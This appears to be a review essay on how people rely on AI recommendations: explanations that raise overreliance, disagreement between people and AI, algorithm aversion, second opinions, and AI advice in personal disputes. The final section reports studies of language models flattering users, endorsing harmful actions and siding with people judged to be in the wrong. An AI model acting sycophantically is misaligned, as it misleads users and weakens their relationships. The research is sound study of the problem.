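Bansal and colleagues designed their own experiment so that blindly following the AI would not be the best strategy. They recruited 1,626 online workers and kept about 100 per condition after screening. Some classified 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, with an AI that was right on 84% of them. Others answered 20 questions from a law-school admission test, with an AI that was right on 65%. In each task, the AI was about as accurate as the average person. Guo and colleagues later reanalysed the law-school part of the experiment.

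One group worked alone, another saw the AI's recommendation and a confidence figure, and the remaining groups also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words or phrases that supported the AI's answer. For the admission questions, it was an argument of one or two sentences. Workers learned after each review whether they had been right. They earned money for each correct answer and a bonus for scoring above 90%. The AI was right 84% of the time, so nobody could earn the bonus by copying it.

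On the beer reviews, people working alone scored 82%. Those who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence figure scored 89%, higher than both the people working alone and the AI. Those who also saw an explanation of the recommended answer scored 88%. The one-point difference was not significant, and explanations produced no significant gain on the other two tasks either.

On the beer reviews and the admission questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as in the 82% example. Bansal and colleagues illustrate how this could happen with a review that opens with praise but ends with criticism. If the AI highlights the praise, the reader may stop there and miss the criticism.

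The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong, people with an explanation did about 5% better than people with only the confidence figure. Most unaided workers could spot the AI's mistakes in this task, so Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed some obvious errors and learned to rely on the system less. An explanation may be less persuasive when the reader can easily see that the answer is wrong.

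However, the AI was wrong on only eight reviews in each set and seven admission questions, so one unusual review could considerably shift the results for wrong recommendations, no matter how many people read it. The explanations were also compared with recommendations that already showed the AI's confidence. A worker who sees that the AI is only 62% confident is already warned that it may be wrong, so explanations might have looked more useful compared with a recommendation alone.

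### Arguments for either answer

An explanation can be full of relevant detail and still be uninformative, as the admission questions show. One of the researchers took the argument for each right answer from a test-preparation book, then wrote arguments for the wrong answers in the same tone and at about the same length. Participants could therefore read a reasonable-looking argument for whichever answer the AI recommended.

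How much weight a reader should give such an argument depends on how often it would convince her if the answer were wrong. Suppose she gives a recommendation a 65% chance of being right. If arguments convince her 80% of the time when the answer is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong, being convinced doubles the odds and should raise her estimate to 79%. If they convince her 80% of the time in both cases, her estimate should stay at 65%, because being convinced is no evidence that the AI answered correctly, though she may have learned something about the question.

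People who become more willing to accept a recommendation after seeing an uninformative explanation are treating the existence of an argument as evidence. Bansal and colleagues relate their results to psychological research in which even wrong explanations made listeners agree. Their experiment does not isolate this effect, because the arguments for right answers were sound and a careful reader could have told them apart from the arguments for wrong ones. Highlighting words at random would be a cleaner test, because any rise in acceptance could not be due to the content.

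### Explanations as a sign of competence

An explanation can also persuade by making the system look competent. A person may reason that an AI that gives good evidence probably knows the subject. *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2023) reports a relevant experiment in which 136 people tried to identify the species of bird in 12 photographs, first alone and then with an AI that was right on six of them. The researchers used an identification test to divide participants into 83 experts, who averaged 84% on it, and 53 non-experts, who averaged 39%.

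Some participants saw a written explanation that described the bird's features. Others saw the three photographs from the AI's training data most similar to the one in question. Half the explanations were correct, whether or not the recommendation was right. Photographs were considered correct if they showed the species the AI had named, so if the AI mistook one warbler for another, three pictures of the wrong warbler counted as a correct explanation.

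In *Imperfections of XAI*, Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025) looked at cases from the same experiment in which an expert had identified the bird correctly and the AI then recommended the wrong species. Experts kept their own answer 57% of the time when the example photographs did not fit the AI's answer, but only 29% of the time when they did. Photographs that fit made the wrong recommendation look well founded and removed the mismatch that otherwise led experts to suspect an error.

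Some of this may have been reasonable. If an AI's examples usually agree when it is right and disagree when it is wrong, their agreement is evidence for its answer. Here the researchers had chosen the cases, so agreement was little evidence of accuracy, but participants had no way of knowing that.

The non-experts depended almost entirely on the AI. Alone, they identified about 6% of the birds in the group with written explanations and 8% in the group with photographs. With the AI's help, their accuracy was as follows:

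| Type of explanation | Correct explanation | Incorrect explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written description | 48.8% | 42.9% |
| Similar photographs | 49.3% | 36.7% |

A non-expert who accepted every recommendation would have scored 50%. Since non-experts could name hardly any birds on their own, most of the loss from incorrect explanations must have come from rejecting correct recommendations. The photographs again had the larger effect. Non-experts switched to the AI's correct answer 26 percentage points more often when the photographs fitted it, but only 3 points more often when the written description was correct. Perhaps novices find it easier to see that three birds look different from one another than to tell that a description is wrong.

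Spitzer and colleagues found little difference in how often non-experts defended their own correct answers, but this result is almost uninformative because the sample was so small. Judging by the reported accuracy figures, non-experts gave only about 46 correct first answers in total, and the analysis could use only those where the AI was wrong. The experiment also had no group that saw recommendations without explanations, so it can show that fitting and misfitting photographs had different effects, but not whether fitting photographs made people more willing to accept advice than no photographs.

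Explanations can mislead even when no researcher has designed them to. Many explanation methods use a second, simpler model to approximate the system's behaviour, and Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that this model must differ from the original in some respects. In *Why do explanations fail?*, Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) distinguish misleading explanations that faithfully account for a wrong prediction from those that misrepresent how the system reached its output. In both cases, the user may fully understand the explanation and have no sign that anything is wrong.

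### Long and fluent explanations

Readers may also judge an explanation by its length or by how confident it sounds. Length can be a useful clue when the author is human, because a detailed account takes effort and is hard to write without knowing the subject. A language model can produce a detailed account of almost anything in seconds, so length is far less useful for judging its explanations.

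In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) found that people generally overestimate the accuracy of language models' answers, as UC Irvine (2025) reports. The researchers call the mismatch between what a model knows and what people think it knows the "calibration gap". They also describe a "discrimination gap", which concerns how well people and models can tell right answers from wrong ones.

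*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, summarises experiments with 301 participants. Longer explanations made people more confident in an AI model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Suppose a reader of short explanations is 75% confident in every right answer and 65% confident in every wrong one. If she accepts answers only when she is at least 70% confident, she accepts all the right ones and rejects all the wrong ones. Longer explanations then raise her confidence in every answer by 10 points, to 85% and 75%. She can still tell right answers from wrong ones as well as before, but she now accepts them all. She could correct for this by raising her threshold to 80%, if she knew how much the extra text had raised her confidence.

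The ratings measure participants' confidence, not their decisions, so they do not show that longer text would lead people to accept more wrong answers. The bird experiment did measure decisions, but it tested a different superficial feature, tone. Morrison and colleagues made some explanations assertive, with words such as "definitely" and "clearly", and others hesitant, with phrases such as "might be". Tone added no information about the bird, and it had no significant effect on how often participants switched to right advice or resisted wrong advice. People may respond to length but not to tone, or they may change their confidence ratings more readily than their decisions. The two experiments used quite different tasks, so it is hard to choose between these possibilities.

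### The illusion of having understood

Someone who reads a clear explanation may feel they understand the problem when they have only followed the text. Koch argues that people find it hard to tell the two apart. A reader who confuses them has little reason to check the recommendation, because the answer seems obvious.

The most relevant experiments in Koch's review are by Fernandes and colleagues, who asked 246 people in one study and 452 in another to solve logical reasoning problems like those on the law-school admission test. In the first study, people with a language model scored about 3 points above a normal baseline but overestimated their own score by about 4 points. The weakest performers normally overestimate themselves the most, but this difference shrank or disappeared when people used the language model.

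The participants had the model's answers as well as its reasoning, so these results can't show how much of the overestimation came from explanations. People could have overestimated themselves because they trusted the answers, even if they didn't believe they understood the problems. Testing people without the AI would be a better measure of their understanding.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants classified buildings by architectural style with an AI that gave written explanations. Incorrect explanations made participants less accurate while they worked with the AI and worse at the task when they later worked alone. They had evidently absorbed some of the false reasons, much as Vicente and Matute's participants kept making an AI's systematic errors. An explanation can therefore do lasting harm even when the recommendation is right,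 because the person may learn a false rule and apply it to other cases.

People can also perform well with an AI without learning much. Koch summarises a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which 994 students used tutoring systems built on a language model. Students with a basic version did 48% better than the control group during practice, but 17% worse in a later test without it. A version designed to protect learning improved practice results by 127% and largely avoided the worse results in the later test. The experiment compared whole tutoring systems, so it is only indirect evidence about explanations.

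Explanations can sometimes help people judge their own abilities and delegate tasks to an AI more sensibly, as in research by von Zahn and colleagues that Koch cites. Koch thinks this happens when an explanation shows how the system's reasoning differs from the person's own. A fluent explanation would not have this effect if the reader never compared it with their own reasoning.

### Trust ratings and actual decisions

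Many researchers judge explanations by asking people whether they trust the system or find the explanation useful. Afroogh and colleagues trace this approach to a 2016 programme by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, which made users' trust the main goal of explainable AI. By that standard, the explanation in the 82% example could count as a success if people said they trusted the system more, even though the share of its wrong recommendations they accepted rose by 20 percentage points.

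Explanations can affect people's decisions more or less than their ratings suggest. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, most participants found the AI's help useful. Fewer found its explanations useful, but the explanations changed how accurate participants were, both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. Participants also preferred a human expert's explanations to machine-generated ones, but the expert's explanations did not make them significantly more accurate. Similarly, Pafla and colleagues' participants rated human highlights as more helpful, but the highlights did not make them significantly more accurate.

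*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on manipulative chatbots rather than explanations, found that one kind of warning reduced people's compliance with manipulative suggestions from 71.7% to 53.7%. The warning did not significantly change how aware of the manipulation people said they were, so a survey would have missed most of its effect. People who trusted AI more complied more often, but the correlation was only 0.22, so differences in stated trust accounted for about 5% of the variation in compliance.

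### Checking as a choice

The mechanisms described so far explain overreliance as a mistake in how people respond to explanations. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue instead that people choose whether to engage with an explanation by weighing the effort it takes against what they gain from a better answer. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance if it makes checking easy, but people have no reason to engage with one that is as hard to check as the original problem.

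In a simplified version of this choice, a right answer is worth 10 points to someone and the AI is right 80% of the time. If she accepts its recommendation unchecked, she earns 8 points on average. If she solves the problem herself, she is certain to get it right, but we subtract 4 points for the effort, which leaves 6. If checking a complicated explanation takes as much effort as solving the problem, she does best to accept the recommendation. But if she can check a simpler explanation for 1 point of effort and correct any error, she earns 9, so checking becomes the best option. If a right answer is instead worth 30 points, accepting earns 24 and solving the problem herself earns 26, so doing the work is better than accepting even without a helpful explanation.

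More generally, checking is worthwhile when

effort of checking < (1 − p) × d × value of a right answer

where p is the probability she gives to the AI being right, and d is the chance that checking will catch and correct an error.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with a total of 731 online workers, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. They found that overreliance depended on the difficulty of the task and the explanation, and on how much money participants could earn. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* reports that people overrelied on the AI less often when its explanations were simpler than the task and when a correct answer earned more. In the last study, the researchers adapted a method that psychologists use to measure the cost of mental effort, and used it to put a value on different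 explanations.

This account also suggests why other experiments found no benefit. Vasconcelos and colleagues think that some explanations did too little to reduce the effort of checking the AI's answer. Bansal and colleagues' beer review task is an example. Workers took around 17 seconds per review and could not confirm the AI's answer from the highlighted words alone, so checking it took about as much effort as doing the task.

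Mazes are an unusually favourable case for explanations, though. A long maze is hard to solve, but if an explanation shows the route to the exit, anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Few judgments about a medical scan or a loan application can be checked this way. An explanation may point a junior doctor to the correct part of a scan, but she still needs to know what a tumour looks like. In the formula, d is close to 1 for the maze and could be close to 0 for the scan, in which case even a check that takes very little effort is not worth making.

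Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, found that explanations marking the features behind a prediction reduced overreliance when decisions were easy but not when they were hard. This appears to contradict the maze studies, where a hard task gives people more reason to use a simple explanation, but the findings are compatible if "hard" means different things. A maze can take a long time to solve even if its solution is easy to check, while a decision that is hard because the person lacks knowledge is also hard to check. Explanations would then help least when people lack knowledge, which is when they most need to catch the AI's errors.

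The cost-benefit account and the idea that explanations signal competence can both be true. An explanation may make checking easier while also raising the person's estimate of the AI's accuracy, which makes checking seem less worthwhile. Suppose a right answer earns 10 points, a person thinks the AI is right 80% of the time, and checking always works but takes effort she values at 1.5 points. Checking raises her expected score by 2 points, so she checks. A new explanation reduces the effort to 1.2 points but also convinces her that the AI is right 90% of the time. Checking would now raise her expected score by only 1 point, so she stops, even though checking has become easier.

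In Bansal and colleagues' tasks with beer reviews and admission questions, when the AI was wrong, people who saw explanations were less accurate than people who saw only its recommendation and confidence figure. This difference is hard to explain by effort alone. If the explanations had only been too laborious to check, people should have ignored them and done as well as the other group. Their lower scores suggest that the explanations also made the AI's answers more convincing, or drew attention away from the evidence against them.

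## When the person and the AI disagree

An explanation that makes an AI's answer more convincing matters most when the person has already reached a different answer. The person must then keep their own answer or give it up, and on a yes/no question exactly one of the two answers is right. This conflict is between a person and an AI, unlike a dispute between people who ask an AI for help.

### Switching and holding firm

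Two rates describe how well someone handles disagreements with the AI. The switching rate is how often she adopts the AI's answer when it is right and her first answer was wrong. A low switching rate means underreliance. The holding rate is how often she keeps her first answer when it was right and the AI is wrong. A low holding rate means overreliance.

Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes/no questions:

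| | Disagreements | Correct final decisions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, person wrong | 60 | 36 (she switches) | 60% |
| Person right, AI wrong | 40 | 30 (she holds firm) | 75% |
| Total | 100 | 66 | 66% |

Always following the AI would give 60% accuracy on these questions, and never following it would give 40%. She switches to the AI's answer 46 times. If she had chosen those 46 cases at random, she would have made about 49 correct decisions on average, so the other 17 of her 66 correct decisions come from recognising which answer is better.

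In general, if q is the share of disagreements in which the AI is right, then

accuracy in disagreements = q × switching rate + (1 − q) × holding rate

She does better than someone who always follows the AI only if

holding rate / (1 − switching rate) > q / (1 − q)

The left side is how many times more often she holds firm when she is right than when she is wrong. In the example it is 75/40, or about 1.9, and the right side is 1.5. The right side grows quickly as the AI becomes more accurate. In the earlier case, where the doctor is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, the right side is about 1.7. If the AI were right 95% of the time, it would rise to about 8.

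Either rate can mislead on its own. With the tool that overdiagnosed dengue fever, participants held firm more often than with the balanced tool, which alone would suggest better judgment, but they also switched to correct answers far less often. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers had not yet agreed on a common set of measures for appropriate reliance, which makes experiments hard to compare.

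The two rates work less well when there are more than two possible answers, because the person and the AI can disagree and both be wrong. People can also avoid choosing between the two answers. Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, studied 34 people who wrote text based on source material with an AI's help. Participants often added the AI's answer to their own correct one, even when the two conflicted.

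### Seeing an algorithm make a mistake

One reason people reject good advice is algorithm aversion. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported in 2015 that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. Westin, Borst and Hilburn, in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, review related research suggesting that people initially trust automation more than a human adviser but are less forgiving of its errors.

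Losing some trust after an error is reasonable. Suppose someone thinks a new system is equally likely to be 90% or 60% accurate, so she expects it to be right 75% of the time. If its first answer is wrong, the probability that it is 90% accurate falls from 50% to 20%, and its expected accuracy falls to 66%. A correct first answer would have raised its expected accuracy only to 78%. A mistake by a colleague of many years would change her estimate of him much less, because she already knows how good he is. Software may also repeat the same error on every similar case, whereas a colleague may have made the error only because he was tired.

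But trusting a system less is not always a reason to stop using it. If she is right only 60% of the time and the system is right 66% of the time, she should still prefer its answer unless something about the case favours her own. Algorithm aversion is clearly a bias when people have seen enough to know that an algorithm is more accurate than human judgment and still choose the human judgment.

### Overrating one's own judgment

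People can also reject good advice because they think they are better at the task than they are. Koch summarises a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, in which those who overestimated their competence tended to rely too little on the AI.

Someone can make this mistake while reasoning correctly. Suppose a person believes she is right 80% of the time and knows that the AI is right 70% of the time, with independent errors. When they disagree, she calculates that she has a 63% chance of being right, so she keeps her answer. If she is actually right only 60% of the time, her chance is 39%. She needs feedback on her own accuracy to correct this error, since she already knows how accurate the AI is. Koch cites work by Ma and colleagues in which people whose confidence better matched their accuracy relied on AI more rationally and made better decisions with it.

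Poor performance may partly explain the association between overestimation and underreliance. People who do badly at a task often overestimate themselves, and they also give more wrong answers for an AI to correct. They could therefore reject more correct recommendations in total without being more stubborn. The switching rate accounts for this by dividing by the number of cases in which the person was wrong and the AI was right.

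Confidence in one's own ability has benefits too. Koch describes a survey by Lee and colleagues of 319 people who use generative AI at work, covering 936 uses. People who trusted the AI more put less effort into critical thinking, while those more confident in their own abilities evaluated and steered its output more actively. These confident people may be more likely to keep a correct judgment when the AI disagrees, although some also stick to mistaken ones.

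However, an AI can affect people's self-confidence. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, also discussed in Koch's review, people's confidence in their own judgments changed with the confidence the AI expressed, and the effect remained after the AI was gone.

### Being contradicted by a machine

Disagreement can also be unpleasant. *Partner or Rival?* (Ansari and Ghasemaghaei, 2026) tested its effects in an experiment with 432 employees. The experiment compared low and high conflict between the employee's judgment and the AI's recommendation, and AIs with cooperative and competitive goals. Some decisions were critical and others were not.

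More conflict caused more cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding inconsistent ideas. Dissonance reduced participants' epistemic motivation (their desire to understand the problem properly) and their social motivation, and increased their aversion to the AI. Conflict caused more dissonance in critical decisions, and still more if participants saw the AI as a competitor. In non-critical decisions, it made little difference whether they saw the AI as a partner or a competitor.

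If these results hold in practice, people will find it hardest to consider an AI's objections when the decision matters most. The proposed sequence of dissonance, loss of motivation and aversion is harder to establish than the effect of conflict. Researchers can control how much an AI disagrees with someone, but all three are responses to that disagreement, and any of them could influence the others.

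Some of this aversion may be rational, as with the clinicians who doubted a system that contradicted them. The effect of seeing the AI as a rival is better evidence of an emotional response, if people had no reason to think a competing AI would give worse advice.

In *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?*, Matthews, Cumings and colleagues (2026) propose a theory of when a disagreement with an AI becomes personal. Someone who thinks of the AI as an advanced tool will treat a disagreement as a technical problem. For example, if an analyst and an AI disagree about whether a vehicle is a threat because she gives more weight to its speed and the AI to its route, they can compare how they weigh the evidence. Someone who thinks of the AI as a teammate may instead see it as unsupportive or as overstepping its role. Resolving that conflict may take a conversation in which the system adapts to how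 the person sees the situation.

Matthews and colleagues call the theory preliminary because few studies have examined such humanlike conflicts with AI. They point to older research suggesting that operators often resolve a conflict by ignoring the machine and using their own judgment. Operators who do this have a switching rate of zero and can't learn when the machine is worth following. If the system has the authority to decide, people cannot ignore it, and Matthews and colleagues expect that a technical disagreement may then turn into resentment.

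### When people prefer the algorithm

People sometimes use recommendations from an AI more than recommendations from humans, which *Does More Advice Help?* calls "algorithm appreciation". Koch cites an experiment by Klingbeil, Gruetzner and Schreck in which just knowing that advice came from an AI could make people rely on it too much in risky decisions, even when it conflicted with other information they had or with their own interests.

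The findings conflict less than they appear to because the studies compare AI with different alternatives. In research reviewed by Westin and colleagues, people expect automation to be more reliable than a human novice but less reliable than a human expert. They may therefore prefer an algorithm's advice to a stranger's, but a specialist's advice to the algorithm's. People also have less reason to avoid an algorithm if they have not yet seen it fail.

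People may reject an AI's recommendation for reasons other than algorithm aversion. *Does More Advice Help?* describes older research on human advisers, which found that people give too much weight to their own opinions and heavily discount advice that differs greatly from those opinions. Someone who ignores an AI might also have ignored a colleague. To identify aversion to algorithms, researchers need to give people the same advice and vary only its apparent source.

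In a field experiment at a large European savings bank, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025, *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*) gave some customers investment advice produced by an AI alone and others advice on which a human banker had the final say. The banker's involvement did not make the advice worse. Customers were more likely to follow advice when a banker was involved, especially for riskier decisions, and following it left them better off. Customers who received pure AI advice therefore seem to have relied on it too little.

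### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

In air traffic control, a "conflict" means two aircraft are on course to come too close together. A controller resolves it by changing the heading or speed of one or both, and several solutions may work. Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013), in *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*, used this range of solutions to test whether controllers would accept automated advice that matched their own way of working. Westin (2017), in *Strategic Conformance*, gives a fuller account of the experiment.

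Sixteen professional controllers in Ireland first resolved conflicts in a simulator without help. In the fourth week of the study, they worked with what they believed was an automated adviser. Half its suggestions were replays of the controller's own earlier solutions, and the other half were different but workable solutions from colleagues. The researchers rotated the traffic patterns and renamed the entry and exit points to disguise the replays, and the controllers said afterwards that they had not recognised them.

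Controllers accepted 75.0% of the replays of their own solutions and 56.6% of their colleagues' solutions. They also accepted more suggestions in busy traffic (74.6%) than in light traffic (57.0%), perhaps because they had less time to evaluate them. Westin reports that controllers rejected 64 of 256 replays (25%), but elsewhere he describes 16 assisted runs per controller, which would make only 128 replays. The counts are therefore less certain than the percentages.

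Controllers may have rejected their own judgment for reasons other than thinking it came from a machine. The researchers had told them that every suggestion would resolve the conflict, though not always in the best way, and had encouraged them to look for solutions they preferred. Westin also considers whether controllers solve the same conflict differently from one occasion to the next, or dislike advice from any source.

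Under the first explanation, about 58% of the replays would have to conflict with the controller's current preference to produce a rejection rate of 25%. This rough estimate assumes that controllers accepted every replay that still matched their preference and rejected 43.4% of the rest, as they did with a colleague's solutions.

Westin and colleagues investigated these explanations with 14 Swedish controllers, who solved the same disguised conflict four times. Ten solved it the same way every time by at least one of four definitions, such as always steering one aircraft behind the other, but only three always turned the same aircraft to the right. A replay could therefore match a controller's earlier solution by the researchers' definition and still differ in a way that mattered to the controller.

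They also told five experienced controllers that some suggestions came from another controller and others from automation. The controllers accepted 19 of 20 suggestions, so the test could not show whether the source affected acceptance. In a questionnaire, they rated the supposedly human solutions as somewhat safer and closer to their own, even though the supposedly automated ones were identical. Some admitted accepting advice they disagreed with. In a separate test, nine trainees accepted 77.8% of suggestions that fitted their own style and 66.7% of those that did not, but the difference was not statistically significant.

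The 25% rejection rate therefore does not measure bias against machines. The experiments suggest that advice is easier to introduce when it fits how people already work. Westin and colleagues propose starting with such advice and gradually moving towards better solutions as trust develops. They acknowledge that matching a controller's style will sometimes reproduce human errors. It could also complicate handovers, because the next controller has to understand what the last one was doing.

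### Asking for a second opinion

Another adviser might help settle a disagreement between a person and an AI. *Does More Advice Help?* reports three preregistered experiments in which online workers, helped by an AI, judged whether film reviews were positive or negative.

In the first experiment, with 428 people, some participants always saw another worker's opinion beside the AI's recommendation. They accepted fewer wrong recommendations but also rejected more right ones, especially when the other worker often disagreed with the AI. Their accuracy did not change significantly, but they took longer and became more confident in their correct decisions. A second experiment, with 516 people, produced similar results whether the researchers attributed the second opinion to a person or to another AI.

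Arithmetic helps explain the result. Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 reviews, and a second adviser is right 70% of the time, with independent errors. The adviser will contradict the AI on 14 of its 20 wrong recommendations but also on 24 of its 80 right ones. Most of the adviser's objections (24 of 38) will therefore be mistaken, and someone who gives every objection the same weight will reject more right recommendations than wrong ones.

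The balance changes if people ask for a second opinion only when they are suspicious. If they ask for one on 60% of the wrong recommendations and 20% of the right ones, the adviser will contradict the AI on about eight wrong recommendations and five right ones, so most objections will be correct.

In the third experiment, some of the 336 participants could request a second opinion. Those who did so at least once accepted fewer wrong recommendations than comparable people without the option, and they did not reject more right ones. This happened only when the second opinions agreed with the AI relatively often. Across everyone who had the option, including those who never used it, the results resembled those of the first two experiments. The benefit may therefore depend on who chooses to ask, and the researchers could only partly account for that by comparing similar people.

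De-Arteaga, Chouldechova and Dubrawski (2022), in *Doubting AI Predictions*, propose a method for choosing an expert who is likely to disagree with an AI trained on several experts' past judgments. The method estimates how the AI's prediction would change if each expert's judgments counted slightly more, then recommends the expert whose influence would push the prediction furthest in the opposite direction. They tested it on six physicians' ratings of 98 medical images. Where the physicians disagreed among themselves, the recommended physician disagreed with the AI in 72% of cases, compared with 64% for a simpler method that modelled each physician separately.

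De-Arteaga and colleagues have not tested whether choosing an expert who is likely to disagree with the AI improves decisions. Such an expert might disagree even when the AI is right, so her disagreement is weak evidence of an error. Her reasons could still be useful if the decision-maker hears them and can judge them.

### Conflicts between people who label data

Companies that train AI systems often ask several people to label each item. When the labels differ, a common solution is to accept the majority's label. If three people are each right 80% of the time on a yes/no question and make independent errors, the majority is right about 90% of the time overall. But when they split two to one, the majority is right only 80% of the time.

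In *Reliance and Automation for Human-AI Collaborative Data Labeling Conflict Resolution* (2022), Michelle Brachman and colleagues tested a system that used AI to help find cases where the majority of labelers was wrong. The system also let users resolve groups of conflicts automatically. The study's 144 online workers had higher accuracy relative to time spent when they could use automation. This measure can improve even when accuracy falls, if people work much faster.

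Workers used automation about equally often whether it applied labels chosen by people or by the AI, so they showed little sign of avoiding or favouring the AI's choices. Showing them both labels may have reduced inappropriate reliance on automation, perhaps because they could tell from differences between the labels which conflicts needed attention.

### Loan officers and well-chosen corrections

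Showing people where to disagree can be more useful than encouraging them to be sceptical in general. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment on this with loan evaluators who worked with an accurate algorithm. The experiment varied whether evaluators could see the main factors behind the algorithm's assessment.

In an ASU News interview, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Tian Lu says that following the algorithm was usually sensible and that the gains came from relatively few corrections. Evaluators were most likely to disagree, and to be right, when the algorithm's stated reasons seemed inconsistent. Seeing the reasons helped them choose better when to disagree, though it did not make them disagree much more often. They rejected fewer qualified applicants without approving significantly more who later defaulted.

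Disagreeing too often made decisions worse. Suppose an algorithm gets 900 of 1,000 yes/no loan decisions right. If evaluators overrule it 50 times and are right in 35 of those cases, the number of correct decisions rises to 920. If they overrule it 200 times and are right in 60, they correct more of its errors but also reverse 140 correct decisions, and the total falls to 820.

*The Power of Disagreement* found that differences in how evaluators and the algorithm made decisions led to more disagreement but did not make working together more valuable. Evaluators needed some indication that the algorithm was wrong in the case at hand. Contradictory reasons can provide that warning, but evaluators would not get it when the algorithm made a mistake for reasons that looked consistent.

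People can also improve on an algorithm by using information it lacks. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, examined records from a small-business lender whose loan officers see an AI's recommendation before deciding. Officers added more to profits when they collected and used more "soft" information, such as impressions of a business that do not appear in its accounts. They added less when they were averse to algorithms, when they were mentally tired, or when their interests differed from the lender's. Soft information was more valuable when the lender judged officers on both the number and the quality of the loans they approved.

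## When people in a dispute turn to an AI for advice or mediation

Disputes between people rarely have a later outcome that shows who was right, whereas a loan officer who overrules an algorithm can find out whether the borrower repaid. If two sisters disagree about who should pay for their father's care, there may never be such an outcome, and both have money at stake. Many people now discuss such conflicts with a language model. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which nearly half of American adults under 30 reported having sought relationship advice from AI.

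### Biases that disputes bring with them

People tend to judge fairness in their own favour. In the 1990s, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of people the same court case and made one person in each pair the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Each side predicted a ruling that suited it, and pairs whose predictions were further apart were less likely to settle.

People also tend to assume that one side's gain is the other's loss. Leigh Thompson and Reid Hastie found in 1990 that many negotiators hold this "fixed-pie" belief even when the two sides care about different things. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) describes an experiment using a dispute that shows what this belief can lead people to miss. A buyer wants a refund for a basketball jersey and has posted a bad review of the seller. Each side divides 100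 points among the issues by importance. The buyer gives 57 points to a full refund and 14 to keeping the review up. The average seller gives 39 points to refusing a refund and 30 to having the review removed.

If the seller refuses a refund and the review stays up, the seller gets 39 points from these two issues and the buyer gets 14. A partial refund gives each side half its refund points. If the seller pays one and the buyer removes the review, the seller gets about 50 points and the buyer about 29. Both do better, but a seller who believes that every gain for the buyer is a loss for him won't look for this deal.

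The third bias is reactive devaluation, the psychologist Lee Ross's term for rating a proposal lower because of who made it. Experiments on it usually keep the proposal the same and change its supposed author. In *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (2002), Israeli Jews rated a real Israeli peace plan less favourably when researchers attributed it to the Palestinians than to Israel's own government. Some suspicion of an opponent's proposal is reasonable, because an opponent will have chosen terms that suit him, but in this study Israel's own side had written the terms.

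### From a private account to a proposed settlement

An AI can enter a dispute at several points. Suppose the elder sister describes the quarrel to a chatbot:

1. She gives her account. She mentions the hospital visits she made, but not that she lives in their father's house without paying rent.
2. The AI advises her on the basis of that account, and may flatter her as well.
3. It proposes that she pay 40% of the costs, a figure that may anchor later negotiations.
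4. The younger sister hears the proposal. She may reject it because it came from a machine, or because it came from her sister's side.

Even an impartial AI can make a dispute worse when each party consults it separately. Suppose two sisters are in a dispute with ten equally weighty considerations, five in favor of each. Each sister tells the AI all five of her own and only two of the other's. The AI will tell each of them that she has the better case, by five to two. Both will go into their next conversation more confident, even though the AI flattered neither of them. A mediator who heard both accounts would count five on each side.

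### Advice that takes the user's side

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user in ways that make its answers less accurate or balanced. Cheng and colleagues measured it by how often 11 language models explicitly endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. The models did this 48% more than human advisers on general requests for advice, where the human advisers did it 39% of the time. On statements about harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models gave explicit endorsements 47% of the time.

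The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts where the community had decided against the writer. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. Reddit users had read the same one-sided accounts, so missing information doesn't explain the difference. But the human rate was 0% because of how the researchers chose the posts, and a model that answered at random would have sided with the writer about half the time. The comparison on general advice is better evidence that the models lean towards the user.

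When an adviser sides with nearly everyone, the adviser's support is little evidence that a person is right. Suppose a woman thinks she is equally likely to be in the right or in the wrong. If an adviser supports 90% of people who are right and 10% of those who are wrong, the adviser's support should raise her probability of being right to 90%. If the adviser still supports 90% of those who are right but also 51% of those who are wrong, it should rise only to 64%. She will be too confident that she is right if she mistakes the second kind of adviser for the first.

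Cheng and colleagues tested the effects of such advice in three preregistered experiments. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the Reddit forum, in which the community had judged the writer to be wrong. They read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the community. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an AI over eight rounds of live chat. Some talked to a sycophantic model, which endorsed users about as often as commercial systems do, and others talked to a non-sycophantic one.

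Afterwards, participants rated how strongly they felt they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour. The table shows the difference sycophantic advice made to these ratings, which used seven-point scales.

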